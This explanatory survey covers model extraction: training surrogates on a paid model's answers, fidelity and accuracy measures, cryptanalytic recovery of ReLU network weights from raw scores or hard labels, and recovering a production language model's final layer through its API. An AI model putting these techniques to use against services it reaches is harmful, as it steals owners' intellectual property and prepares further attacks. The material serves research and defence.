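# How closely a surrogate model can match a proprietary model using queries alone

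## What it means for a copy to match the original

Model extraction, which many papers call model stealing, means building a working copy of a machine-learning model using only its answers. Companies that sell access to a model usually keep it on their own servers. A customer sends an input, gets an output back and pays for the request, without seeing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), code or training data. But the customer keeps the answers, and can train a second model on a few thousand inputs paired with their answers. Published papers often report that such copies reach 90 percent or more of the original's accuracy. A copy can do well on one measure and badly on another, so the meaning of that figure depends on the measure used.

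Google's Cloud Vision service is one example of a proprietary model. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes it as a classifier that Google trained on large amounts of its own data and offered ready for use. The attacker in that paper knew neither its architecture nor its training data. To make the arithmetic easier to follow, suppose instead that a company sells a classifier that sorts photographs into ten kinds of object, and that a customer with an ordinary account wants a classifier that behaves the same way.

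The company's model is the target (also called the victim, oracle or original), and the copy is the surrogate (also called the substitute, extracted or stolen model). The copier has query-only access, meaning they can only send inputs and read outputs. This excludes attacks that measure a chip's power use or response time, which *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) treats as a separate family with different assumptions.

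### From queries to a copy

The copier starts by choosing inputs. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted 47 papers on copying image classifiers by where the inputs came from. Some copiers had images from the same distribution as the target's training data, some had other images of the same subject, some had unrelated images, and some generated their own without any real images. The choice matters a good deal. When Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) sent random noise in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, their surrogates failed to learn from the answers.

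Next the copier sends the inputs and records the outputs. The number of inputs is the query budget, which determines the cost of the copy and the risk that the owner notices. The cost can be small. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, reported that Google let owners of models on its prediction service charge other users $0.50 or more per 1,000 queries. At the minimum price, 100,000 queries cost $50.

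The third step is to turn the answers into a model. Usually the copier picks an architecture suited to the task and trains it until its outputs fit the recorded answers. This is a form of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, which engineers also use on their own models to make smaller ones. For some simple targets the copier can skip training and solve for the parameters. Logistic regression, a basic two-class model, takes d numbers as input and returns a probability

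p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)),

where w holds d weights and β is one further constant. The logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), equals w·x + β, so every answer gives the copier one linear equation. Tramèr and colleagues point out that d + 1 random queries will, with high probability, yield all d + 1 unknowns. Exact recovery of neural networks is also possible, under much narrower conditions.

Finally, the copier tests the surrogate on inputs not used in its training. If the result is poor, the copier can repeat the process with better inputs. Papernot and colleagues used this approach to copy a model that read handwritten digits. They began with about ten images of each digit, had the target label them, and trained a first surrogate. They then shifted each image slightly in a direction that changed the surrogate's score for the image's label, had the target label the shifted images, and trained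 again.

How much the copier learns from one query depends on the form of the answer. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish several levels of access, which for one photograph of a dog might look like this:

- a hard label, which names only the predicted class: "dog";
- the label with its confidence score: "dog, 0.72";
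- the top few scores: "dog, 0.72; fox, 0.20";
- scores for all ten classes, which add up to 1;
- the raw scores, or logits, from which the model computes those probabilities.

A hard label is the same whether the target gave "dog" a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, so the copier cannot tell how confident the target was. Probabilities show that confidence but do not fully determine the raw scores. They are usually computed from the raw scores z as pᵢ = e^zᵢ / Σⱼ e^zⱼ, and adding the same number to every score leaves them unchanged. Some image services also return a map of the regions that most influenced the prediction. Language models return generated text, and two differently worded replies may both be right, so "the same answer" needs its own definition.

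### Accuracy, fidelity and the other measures

Here f is the target, g is the surrogate, and the test set has N inputs xᵢ with true answers yᵢ. The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which a model gives the true answer. For the target and the surrogate respectively it is

a = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]  and  b = (1/N) Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = yᵢ].

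Relative accuracy is the surrogate's accuracy divided by the target's. Claims that a copy "reaches 90 percent of the original" often refer to this ratio. It can exceed 100 percent, because a surrogate can be right more often than its target.

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two models give the same answer, right or wrong:

F = (1/N) Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)].

This formula does not use the true answers, so a copier can measure fidelity on unlabelled photographs by making one more query for each, whereas measuring accuracy requires knowing what the photographs show. Fidelity is also defined for a specific set of inputs, called the reference inputs, and the same two models can score very differently on ordinary photographs and on random pixels.

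Functional equivalence is the limit of fidelity, where g(x) = f(x) for every possible input x, including inputs that no customer would send. Testing every input is infeasible. Papernot and colleagues note that an input with M components, each of which can take K values, has K^M versions. Two models could also give identical outputs but compute them differently. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, give the example of the sorting algorithms Quicksort and Mergesort, which always return the same list but use different steps.

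Transferability concerns adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model changes its answer. The copier crafts M such inputs xⱼ′ from originals xⱼ, so that each fools the surrogate, and counts how many also fool the target:

T = (1/M) Σ 1[f(xⱼ′) ≠ f(xⱼ)],  where g(xⱼ′) ≠ g(xⱼ) for every j.

Transferability is the least settled of these measures. Oliynyk and colleagues found that twelve papers had used different methods to craft adversarial examples and had set the maximum alteration anywhere from 0.01 to 0.9. Larger alterations fool more models, so the papers' scores are not comparable. A high score is also weak evidence of a close copy, because adversarial examples often transfer between models that were not copied from one another. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports this for models with different architectures or training sets that learned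 the same task.

The names of the measures vary from paper to paper. Tramèr and colleagues use "extraction accuracy" for the rate at which the copy agrees with the target, which is fidelity in the sense above. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao et al., 2025) lists extraction accuracy and fidelity as separate metrics but describes both as agreement with the target's predictions. A reader who sees "99% extraction accuracy" has to check whether the figure measures agreement with the correct answers or with the target.

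### Theft and reconnaissance

Which measure matters depends on what the copy is for. *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’: Ask ‘Why?’*, a short essay by Jagielski and Papernot (2020), divides copiers into those motivated by theft and those motivated by reconnaissance.

A thief copies a model to avoid much of what its owner paid for data collection, for engineers to find a good design, and for training. Accuracy is the natural measure of such a copy, because the thief gains nothing by reproducing the target's mistakes. If the target mistakes a certain breed of dog for a fox, the thief would rather have a surrogate that gets the breed right.

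Reconnaissance means copying a model to prepare for something else, usually another attack. Tramèr and colleagues give spam filters and malware detectors as examples. An attacker with a good copy of a spam filter can use it to find a message that gets through, then send only that message to the real filter. The attacker wants to exploit the target's mistakes, so a surrogate that corrects them is a worse copy. Papernot and colleagues, who had this use in mind, say that they choose queries to approximate the target's decision boundaries (the borders in input space where the predicted class changes) with few queries, not to make the surrogate accurate. A target classifier hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24 percent of the inputs that they crafted using their surrogate.

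Jagielski and Papernot illustrate the conflict with a drawing of crosses, dots and three straight lines meant to separate them. The target's line puts two crosses and two dots on the wrong side. A second line runs at a slightly different angle but leaves every point on the same side as the target's line does, including the four misplaced ones. Its fidelity on the drawn points is therefore perfect, and an attacker should prefer it. A third line, which a thief should prefer, separates all the crosses from all the dots, so it is more accurate than the target but less faithful to it.

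Like the attacker, an auditor may need a copy that reproduces the target's errors, but for a legitimate purpose. For example, an auditor who can study only a copy in detail may want to know whether the target makes more errors on photographs from poor countries. A more accurate surrogate would hide the fault. Jagielski and colleagues describe a similar use, though they have an adversary in mind. They note that the holder of a functionally equivalent copy could inspect whether its internal representations reveal attributes of the input unrelated to the task.

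Some kinds of reconnaissance need a surrogate that matches the target's confidence as well as its labels. In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data from how confident the model is about that record. A surrogate that always predicts the same class as the target, but with different confidence, could have a fidelity of 100 percent by the formula above and still serve this attacker poorly.

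*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, still describes extraction both as reproducing someone's intellectual property and as a way to analyse a model offline and launch further attacks without the original's access controls and usage limits.

### How far accuracy fixes fidelity

Many papers report only accuracies. From these, a reader can calculate a range for fidelity, but it is often wide.

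The lower end comes from counting errors. The target errs on a share 1 − a of the test and the surrogate on a share 1 − b. Even if they never err on the same input, at least one of them errs on no more than (1 − a) + (1 − b) of the test. On everything else, a share of at least a + b − 1, both are right and so agree. For the upper end, note that the models must disagree wherever one is right and the other wrong. If their accuracies differ, the better model is right on at least |a − b| of the test where the other fails. Together,

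a + b − 1 ≤ F ≤ 1 − |a − b|,

with zero as the lower limit if a + b is below 1. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, gives the same limits in terms of disagreement, which lies between the difference of the two error rates and their sum.

Suppose the photograph classifier is right on 90 percent of 1,000 test images and its surrogate on 81 percent. Relative accuracy, the kind of figure reported in abstracts, is 81 / 90, or 90 percent. The target makes 100 errors and the surrogate 190, and how closely the surrogate matches the target depends on which images each gets wrong and how it labels them.

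| How the errors fall | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong, same answer | Both wrong, different answers | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two models never err on the same image | 710 | 290 | 0 | 0 | 71% |
| Independent errors, two classes | 729 | 252 | 19 | 0 | about 75% |
| The surrogate errs wherever the target does, with other wrong answers | 810 | 90 | 0 | 100 | 81% |
| The surrogate errs wherever the target does, with the same wrong answers | 810 | 90 | 100 | 0 | 91% |

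The surrogate reproduces none of the target's errors in the first case and all of them in the last, yet its relative accuracy is 90 percent in both. A thief would have no reason to prefer either copy, but the difference matters to an attacker or auditor.

The second row uses a formula from Geirhos and colleagues for two decision makers with accuracies a and b whose errors are independent. They are both right with probability ab and both wrong with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), which gives 0.729 + 0.019 = 0.748. This is the agreement rate for two classes, where two wrong answers must be the same. With ten classes, wrong answers can differ, and if they spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, agreement falls to about 73 percent. The third row is possible only with three or more classes. Geirhos and colleagues would count its last 100 images as agreement, because their measure checks only whether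 both models were right or both wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that a similarity measure should treat different wrong answers as disagreement, as the definition of fidelity above does.

The agreement rate expected if two models made errors independently is a useful baseline, but it predicts their actual agreement poorly. Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen standard image networks trained on the same large dataset and found that their errors were remarkably consistent across architectures. Some images are hard for all of these networks, so two models can agree well above the independent rate without either having learned from the other.

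If target and surrogate both score 99 percent on the same test set, fidelity cannot fall below 98 percent, even if the copier sent no queries and trained on public data instead. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that accurate classifiers should agree more often in general, and researchers have devised chance-corrected scores to allow for this. A fidelity figure therefore needs to be compared with other figures. Two useful ones are the no-query baseline, which is the score of a model the copier could have trained without querying the target, and retraining agreement, which is the rate at which models trained on the same data with different random choices agree with one another.

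The less accurate two equally accurate models are, the more they can disagree. If both are 90 percent accurate, the copy has a relative accuracy of 100 percent, but the two may disagree on up to a fifth of the test. If both are 60 percent accurate, they may disagree on up to four fifths.

Jagielski and colleagues report both accuracy and fidelity for a real pair of models. Their target classified CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 95.75 percent accuracy. The copier had the target's training images without their labels, queried the target with 4,000 of them, and produced a surrogate with 93.29 percent accuracy and 93.99 percent fidelity. The surrogate's relative accuracy is 97.4 percent, but the two accuracies alone are consistent with any fidelity from 89.0 to 97.5 percent.

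The same numbers limit how many of the target's mistakes the surrogate could have reproduced. Both models were right on at most 93.29 percent of the images, so identical mistakes make up at least 0.7 percentage points of their agreement. Both were right on at least 89.04 percent, which is 4.95 points below the measured fidelity. Each image on which both models err means one more on which both are right, above that minimum, so identical mistakes can account for at most half of the 4.95 points, or about 2.5 points. The target's errors total 4.25 points, so the surrogate reproduced between about 16 and 58 percent of them. This range is approximate because the results summarise five trials.

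## Proofs and exact recovery: when a copy can be perfect

A surrogate trained on a target's answers will usually disagree with the target somewhere. For some models, the copier can instead calculate the weights directly, and the copy may then match the target on every input anyone tries. Since 2019, researchers have extended this approach from linear models to small neural networks with several layers. They have also proved that it cannot work for every network with a reasonable amount of effort.

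### What queries can determine

Most of this research concerns one simple kind of neural network, made of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant (its bias), and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer omits the ReLU and returns raw scores. The network is fully connected if every neuron receives every number from the previous layer.

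Even with unlimited queries, a copier could not determine exactly which weights the owner has. Jagielski and colleagues point out that rescaling a neuron can leave the outputs unchanged. For example, doubling all the weights and the bias going into a neuron and halving the weights going out has no effect, because ReLU(2t) = 2·ReLU(t). Changing the order of the neurons in a layer makes no difference either, nor does adding a "dead" neuron that never contributes to the output. Many different networks therefore behave identically, and the most a copier can find through queries is one that is functionally equivalent to the owner's.

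In 1994 Fefferman proved something close to the converse for networks that use a smooth S-shaped function in place of the ReLU. According to *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025), the output of such a network determines its architecture and weights, apart from trivial changes like those above. This result assumes the output is known for every input, but a copier sees it for only a finite number of inputs. Three results in the paper by Jagielski and colleagues show how much this limit can matter.

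Some small networks take an enormous number of queries to copy. One example is a network whose output is zero everywhere except inside one small box, which confines each of k inputs to a narrow range. If every input can take p different values, there are p^k places where the box could be. A query that misses the box returns zero and rules out only one of them, so in the worst case the copier needs about p^k queries. Such a network needs layers no more than 3k neurons wide, because three ReLUs can make a function that is non-zero only on a chosen interval. For images with 256 levels of brightness and k = 3, a network nine neurons wide could take 16.8 million queries to copy. With k = 10, the number is about 10^24.

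This rules out any method that guarantees functional equivalence for every network on a realistic budget, but not high fidelity. In the k = 3 example, a model that always returns zero, built without any queries, would agree with the target on all but one in 16.8 million inputs.

A copier who has found the right weights may also be unable to prove it. Jagielski and colleagues show that testing whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard even with both sets of weights in view, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Their proof uses the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. They construct a network whose inputs, each 0 or 1, select numbers from the list, and whose output is non-zero only if the selected numbers add up to the total. Anyone who could quickly decide whether this network is equivalent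 to one that always returns zero could also quickly solve the subset sum problem. Testing a particular pair of small networks may still be easy.

The remaining result, from Das and colleagues, concerns the use of training to copy deep networks with random weights. It covers statistical query algorithms, a broad class of learning methods that use their data only through noisy averages. The class includes stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a network. The number of samples these methods need grows exponentially with the depth of the target, so ordinary training cannot copy deep random networks with high fidelity from a practical number of samples. The theorem does not establish how hard trained networks are to copy, since their weights are far from random. It also does not apply to direct recovery methods, which compare individual answers instead of averaging over many.

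### Solving for the weights of a linear model

Logistic regression is the easiest case, since each query gives one linear equation in the weights and the constant β. Suppose the target takes two numbers as input and the copier sends three queries:

| Input | Probability returned | Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1.0 | β = −1.0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.7311 | 1.0 | w₁ + β = 1.0 |
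| (0, 1) | 0.1824 | −1.5 | w₂ + β = −1.5 |

The solution, w₁ = 2, w₂ = −0.5 and β = −1, completes the copy. A model that took a 28-by-28-pixel image would have 784 weights plus β, so copying it would take 785 queries, provided no equation follows from the others. The copier doesn't need training data or any knowledge of what the inputs mean.

The method depends on the precision of the answers. If the service rounded its probabilities to two decimal places, the same three queries would give w₁ = 1.99, w₂ = −0.52 and β = −0.99, which are close but not exact. An answer rounded up to 1.00 would be useless, because its log-odds are infinite. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless copied models on live services this way, and used a different method to copy decision trees there.

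Hard labels show where the decision boundary lies, though they give no equations of this kind. If one input gets the label "spam" and another does not, the copier can query the midpoint between them, keep the half of the line where the label changes, and repeat. Each round halves the uncertainty about the crossing point, where w·x + β = 0. In general, d such points fix the boundary, and therefore all the weights up to a common scale. The copy then gives the same labels as the target but not the same confidence. In 2005, Lowd and Meek published a labels-only attack on linear classifiers and applied it to spam filters.

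### Recovering a network from its kinks

A ReLU network is made of linear pieces. As an input moves along a straight line, the output changes linearly until some neuron switches between zero and a positive value, and then the slope changes. An input at which a neuron is about to switch is called a critical point, and the change in slope there reveals the neuron's weights.

A network with two inputs and a single neuron is enough to show how:

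f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − 4x₂ + 1).

The copier, who knows none of these numbers, sends inputs along a line and finds a kink at (0, 0.25). Near that point, the slope changes by 6 in the x₁ direction and by 12 in the x₂ direction, so the second weight is twice the first in magnitude. Moving in both directions at once changes the slope by 6. Weights with the same sign would have changed it by 18, so the signs are opposite and the weights are in the ratio 1 to −2. The neuron's sum is zero at the kink, so the bias is 0.5 on the same scale.

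The copier still has to find out which side of the kink the neuron is active on. Here it is the side where the output rises, since the output stays at zero on the other. The copy is 6·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5), which has different weights from the target but gives the same output for every input.

Real networks have many neurons, but only one of them switches in a small enough step around a critical point. The others contribute the same slope on both sides, so they cancel when the copier subtracts one side's slope from the other's. Jagielski and colleagues used this to attack networks with one hidden layer, a single layer of neurons between the inputs and the final scores. An earlier method by Milli and colleagues had assumed that the target would return its slopes on request, but the new attack estimated them from pairs of ordinary answers.

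The attack searched for kinks along random lines. In each interval, it measured the slope at both ends, extended the two straight lines until they met, and queried the target at that point. If the output matched the predicted value, the interval held a single kink; otherwise it held more than one, and the attack searched a smaller interval. Because the networks had fewer neurons than inputs, the attack could find an input that set every neuron's sum to zero, then change one sum at a time to determine which side of each kink was active. Once it knew the first layer, it solved a system of linear equations to find the rest.

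The targets were classifiers for MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, and returned raw scores as 64-bit numbers. For networks with 12,500, 25,000 and 50,000 parameters, the copy gave the same label as the target on all 10,000 test images. With 100,000 parameters, it disagreed on two of them, for a fidelity of 99.98 percent. The attack used about 150,000 queries (2^17.2) for the smallest network and about 1.2 million (2^20.2) for the largest. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of weights, so no method could use far fewer without other information about the target.

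Since the attack never uses training data, it works equally well on an inaccurate model. The authors also copied CIFAR-10 classifiers, the smallest of which was 29.2 percent accurate, and reported that copies of models with fewer than 200,000 parameters agreed with the originals on the entire test set.

The disagreements at larger sizes came from numerical errors. About once in 10,000 estimates, the attack got a slope badly wrong. This corrupted one weight, then the neuron's bias, and therefore every output that depended on the neuron. Jagielski and colleagues corrected much of this error by holding the recovered first-layer weights fixed and training the rest, and reached 99.31 percent fidelity on an MNIST network with 400,000 parameters.

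### Approximate equivalence and deeper networks

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so recovered weights are never quite exact, and agreement on 10,000 labels is a crude test of how close they are. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, proposed a finer one. For a set of inputs S, two models f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent if

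Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from S.

So the outputs differ by at most ε on all but a share δ of the inputs. If δ is zero, ε is the worst error anywhere in S. This definition is stricter than matching labels because it compares scores. Copies from the earlier attack had matched almost every label on digits for networks with about 100,000 parameters, but when Carlini and colleagues ran that attack on a network with 100,480 parameters and a single output, the bound on the copy's worst-case error was about 34. Their own attack reduced the bound to about 4 × 10^−8, using 2^21.5 queries (about 3 million).

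Measuring ε is difficult. For δ = 10^−9, the researchers compared the two models on a billion random inputs. For δ = 0, they mostly compared the recovered weights with the true ones and calculated how much the differences could change the output. A real copier could not use this second method because it requires the target's weights.

The attack also worked on networks with more than one hidden layer. Once the first layer is known, the copier can calculate what the second layer receives and search for kinks there. Carlini and colleagues recovered a network with two hidden layers and 4,020 parameters to a worst-case error of about 7 × 10^−13, and one with three hidden layers and 1,110 parameters to about 9 × 10^−8. The obstacle they reported was determining each neuron's sign, meaning which side of its kink is active. The copier cannot freely set each neuron's sum in a deep layer, so their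 method generally had to try combinations of signs, and a layer of n neurons has 2^n of them.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues (2024) removed most of this guesswork. At a critical point, they nudged the input to affect one neuron as much as possible and its neighbours as little as possible, compared the change in output on the two sides, and took a majority vote over many critical points. They reported success on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, or about 1.2 million parameters. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* that the experiment tested only the signs and took the size of every weight as known. The 1.2 million figure is therefore not directly comparable with the earlier 4,020.

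Foerster and colleagues combined the steps for finding weights and signs into a complete attack, which recovered an MNIST network with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters in 98 minutes. Finding signs now took as little as 0.002 percent of the attack's time on larger models, and finding the weights had become the bottleneck. When Liu and colleagues applied this attack to an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons, it recovered six of the 16 neurons in the fourth layer in 36 hours, even though they had supplied the correct weights of the first three layers.

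One reason is that neurons deep in the network often receive zeros. If a neuron in the previous layer is switched off at a critical point, the weight connecting the two has no effect there and can't be recovered from the slopes. The copier has to find other critical points where both are active. Liu and colleagues improved this search and the filtering of kinks from other layers, and recovered two networks from start to finish, each with eight hidden layers of eight neurons. The MNIST network had roughly 6,800 parameters and took close to 300 million queries. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues report a result consistent with this explanation in *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026). Even with access to the target's internal values, they recovered no neurons in the deepest hidden layer of their largest ReLU network, but they recovered between 51 and 57 with Leaky ReLU, a variant that passes on a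 fraction of each negative value.

Liu and colleagues recovered 99.68 percent of the weights that could affect the output of the eight-layer MNIST network. But over 90 percent of the weights in such a network are in its first layer, which is the easiest to recover. In the last four hidden layers, they recovered between 85 and 93 percent. The missing weights had no effect on 74.8 percent of inputs. On those inputs the copy's relative error was at most 3 × 10^−5, but there was no such guarantee on the rest. More queries would not have helped much, because some of the missing weights did not show up at any critical point the attack could use. One of these weights alone affected the output on 11 percent of inputs.

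This count used random inputs with each coordinate between −1,000 and 1,000. Images of digits fill only a tiny part of that space, so the percentage for them could be higher or lower than 74.8.

Doubling the width stopped the attack. On the network with eight layers of 16 neurons, it got as far as the seventh layer, where it found 12 of the 16 neurons, with low precision. When Liu and colleagues instead attacked each layer separately, using perfect copies of the layers before it, they recovered at least 93 percent of the relevant weights in every layer. The full attack was again stopped by small numerical errors, which grow from one layer to the next.

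### Recovery from hard labels

All of these attacks need the target's raw scores. According to *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), the researchers who developed the early ones regarded a service that returned only labels as safe. The paper showed that it is not, but its attack took exponential time. A year later, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues described an attack whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

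This method extends the boundary search used for linear models to ReLU networks, whose decision boundary is made of flat pieces and bends wherever a neuron switches on or off. The copier finds points on the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between inputs with different labels, works out which way the boundary faces, and looks for bends. Each bend gives partial information about one neuron. After collecting enough bends, the copier must group them by neuron, and can then solve for each neuron's weights.

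In practice the sorting was too slow to carry out. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues estimated that a real attack would have to compare a million points with one another, which would take weeks, and they left this time out of their demonstration. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster test, which cut the sorting time from an estimated 847 hours to about a minute in an experiment with 2,000 points.

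Recovery still took billions of queries. On an MNIST network with 64 neurons in each hidden layer, Chen and colleagues needed about 21 million queries to recover the first layer and 1.8 billion for the second. They stopped after 4.9 billion, with 26 of the 64 neurons in the third layer recovered. They also recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights to every part of an image, so bends from different neurons all help determine the same weights. This took 2.1 billion queries and did not include the fully connected layers that follow.

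In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) describe what they believe is the first complete recovery of trained deep networks from labels alone. Earlier experiments on trained networks had looked inside the target for some steps, especially to find signs. Ito and colleagues instead worked out the signs from bends they had already collected, with no further queries. Their targets had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons and classified digits or small pictures of clothing. The attack recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never active, and the copies gave the same label as the target on over 98 percent of 100,000 inputs.

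Those inputs were random noise, and a classifier may well give most noise the same few labels. That would make agreement easier, so the recovery of nearly all the neurons is the more convincing part of the result. Labels can also never determine the scores because, as the authors note, adding the same function to the scores of all classes leaves every label unchanged.

The table lists the query counts for several of these recoveries and what they would cost at $0.50 per 1,000 queries, which Tramèr and colleagues reported as the minimum price on Google's prediction service.

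| Recovery | Target | Answers used | Queries | Cost | Closeness of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | 1 hidden layer, 50,000 parameters | Raw scores, 64-bit | 600,000 | $300 | Same label on all 10,000 test digits |
| Carlini and colleagues | 1 hidden layer, 100,480 parameters | Raw score, 64-bit | 3 million | $1,500 | Worst-case error 4 × 10^−8 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 2 hidden layers, 4,020 parameters | Raw score, 64-bit | 370,000 | $185 | Worst-case error 7 × 10^−13 |
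| Liu and colleagues | 8 hidden layers, about 6,800 parameters | Raw score, 64-bit | 300 million | $150,000 | Relative error at most 3 × 10^−5 on 75% of inputs |
| Chen and colleagues | LeNet-5, convolutional layers only | Hard labels | 2.1 billion | $1 million | Worst-case error 4 × 10^−9 for these layers |

The networks recovered for a few hundred dollars are far smaller than any a company would sell, and recovery costs rise steeply when the network is deeper or its answers are less informative.

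### One layer of a production language model

In one case, researchers recovered exact information about the weights of large commercial models, though only about a single layer. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, exploited the last step of a language model. This step turns an internal list of H numbers into a score for each of the V word fragments in the model's vocabulary, by multiplying the list by a table of weights with V rows and H columns. V is usually much larger than H.

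As a result, each answer's list of V scores is a mixture of the same H columns. If a copier collects the scores for more than H different prompts and stacks them in a matrix, the rank of the matrix (the number of independent directions in it) is H. The same calculation yields the table of weights, up to an unknown linear transformation that the earlier layers could absorb. The services did not return all V scores at once, but they showed the highest ones and let customers raise the scores of chosen fragments, so the researchers could work out the rest.

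"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 and found that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. It also determined the hidden dimension of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000. A final layer produces no text without the layers before it, so fidelity does not apply to this kind of copy. The attack succeeded because the model's last step is linear. In a small ReLU network, recovering one layer gives access to the next, but recovering this final layer does not.

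### Which assumptions commercial models break

Carlini and colleagues say their attack requires knowledge of the target's architecture, freedom to send any numbers as input, complete outputs, 64-bit arithmetic, a single output and ReLU activations. They thought only the ReLU requirement was fundamental. Later work has relaxed several of these requirements, but a commercial model usually violates more than one at once.

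Precise outputs are the hardest requirement to do without. The copier estimates a slope by subtracting two nearly equal outputs and dividing by a small step, which magnifies any rounding error. With a step of 0.0001, an error of 0.001 in the output becomes an error of 10 in the slope, while an error of 10^−16 becomes 10^−12. A larger step would help, but in a big network it would soon cross another kink, where the slope changes. Owners often run large models in 16-bit arithmetic, which keeps about three significant digits. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) says existing attacks do not apply to the 16-bit convolutional networks it studies, both because of this low precision and because the attacks target small or simple architectures.

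An owner can create the same difficulty deliberately. Carlini and colleagues say that adding noise to the computation would easily break their attack. Returning only labels would also break it. The newer attacks work with labels alone, but they need far more queries and still assume precise arithmetic inside the target.

Another problem is that the attacks send arbitrary real numbers as inputs, including ones far outside the range of any image. A service that accepts ordinary image files allows only 256 values per colour channel, so the smallest possible step is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. A language model accepts only discrete word fragments, so an attacker can't send an input halfway between two of them.

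The copier of a commercial model may not know its architecture either. Two papers address the assumption that the architecture is known: *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and, for convolutional networks, *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026). The ReLU requirement has also loosened. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) deals with a ReLU variant with an adjustable slope for negative values, and Chen and colleagues mention attacks on other non-linear activations.

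The remaining limit is size. The largest network that Jagielski and colleagues recovered with more than 99 percent fidelity on MNIST had 400,000 parameters and one hidden layer. In the same paper, they used training to copy an image classifier with 193 million parameters.

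## Benchmark experiments: where the figures of 90 percent and more come from

Recovering the weights directly works only for small networks, so anyone copying a larger model usually has to train a surrogate on the target's answers. The best-known figures above 90 percent come from experiments of this kind, in which the same researchers act as both the owner and the copier.

### The standard design

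The researchers train a target on a public dataset, such as CIFAR-10, treat it as a closed service and train a surrogate on its outputs. They then score both models on the dataset's test split, which they kept out of training.

*Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses a simple version of this design. It splits each dataset into 60 percent for training the target, 20 percent for the copier and 20 percent for testing. With 10,000 records, the target would train on 6,000, the copier could use 2,000 as queries, and the final scores would be computed on the remaining 2,000.

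The researchers own the target, so they know its accuracy and can measure anything else about it. But the target's training data, the copier's queries and the test inputs all come from one source, so the scores measure how the surrogate behaves on data like the target's training data. A real copier may have no data that similar to the owner's. Several well-known papers made the copier's task harder by taking the queries from elsewhere, though they still tested the surrogate on the target's own task.

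### Copying with unrelated photographs

In *Copycat CNN*, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018) reported that all their surrogates reached at least 93.7 percent of the target's accuracy, an often-cited figure. They had about 3.4 million photographs from ImageNet and COCO, two large public collections, and received only hard labels from the target.

One target sorted faces into seven expressions. It returned one of the seven for any image, even a photograph of a bus, and the surrogate was trained on millions of answers like this. A second target sorted photographs into nine kinds of object, and a third classified satellite images by whether they showed a pedestrian crossing. The test for faces was stricter than the standard design because the test images came from a different dataset than the target's training images.

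The surrogates' relative accuracy was 93.7 percent for faces, 98.6 percent for objects and 99.2 percent for crossings. The abstract's "at least 93.7%" is the figure for faces. When the copier also had unlabelled images of the right subject, accuracy for faces rose to 98.6 percent, while the other two figures hardly changed.

The copier had some advantages besides the number of queries. Target and surrogate shared an architecture, VGG-16, and both started from a network already trained on faces or on ImageNet. The photographs were also more closely related to the object task than the description suggests, since ImageNet includes many pictures of dogs, ships and trucks. Correia-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that all their tasks had few classes.

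They did not report fidelity, although they expected a perfect copy to get the same images right and wrong as its target. The object classifiers had accuracies of 95.3 and 94.0 percent, so fidelity could be anywhere from 89.3 to 98.7 percent. For faces, the accuracies were 88.7 and 83.0 percent, so fidelity could be anywhere from 71.7 to 94.3 percent. The face figures are all averages over the classes.

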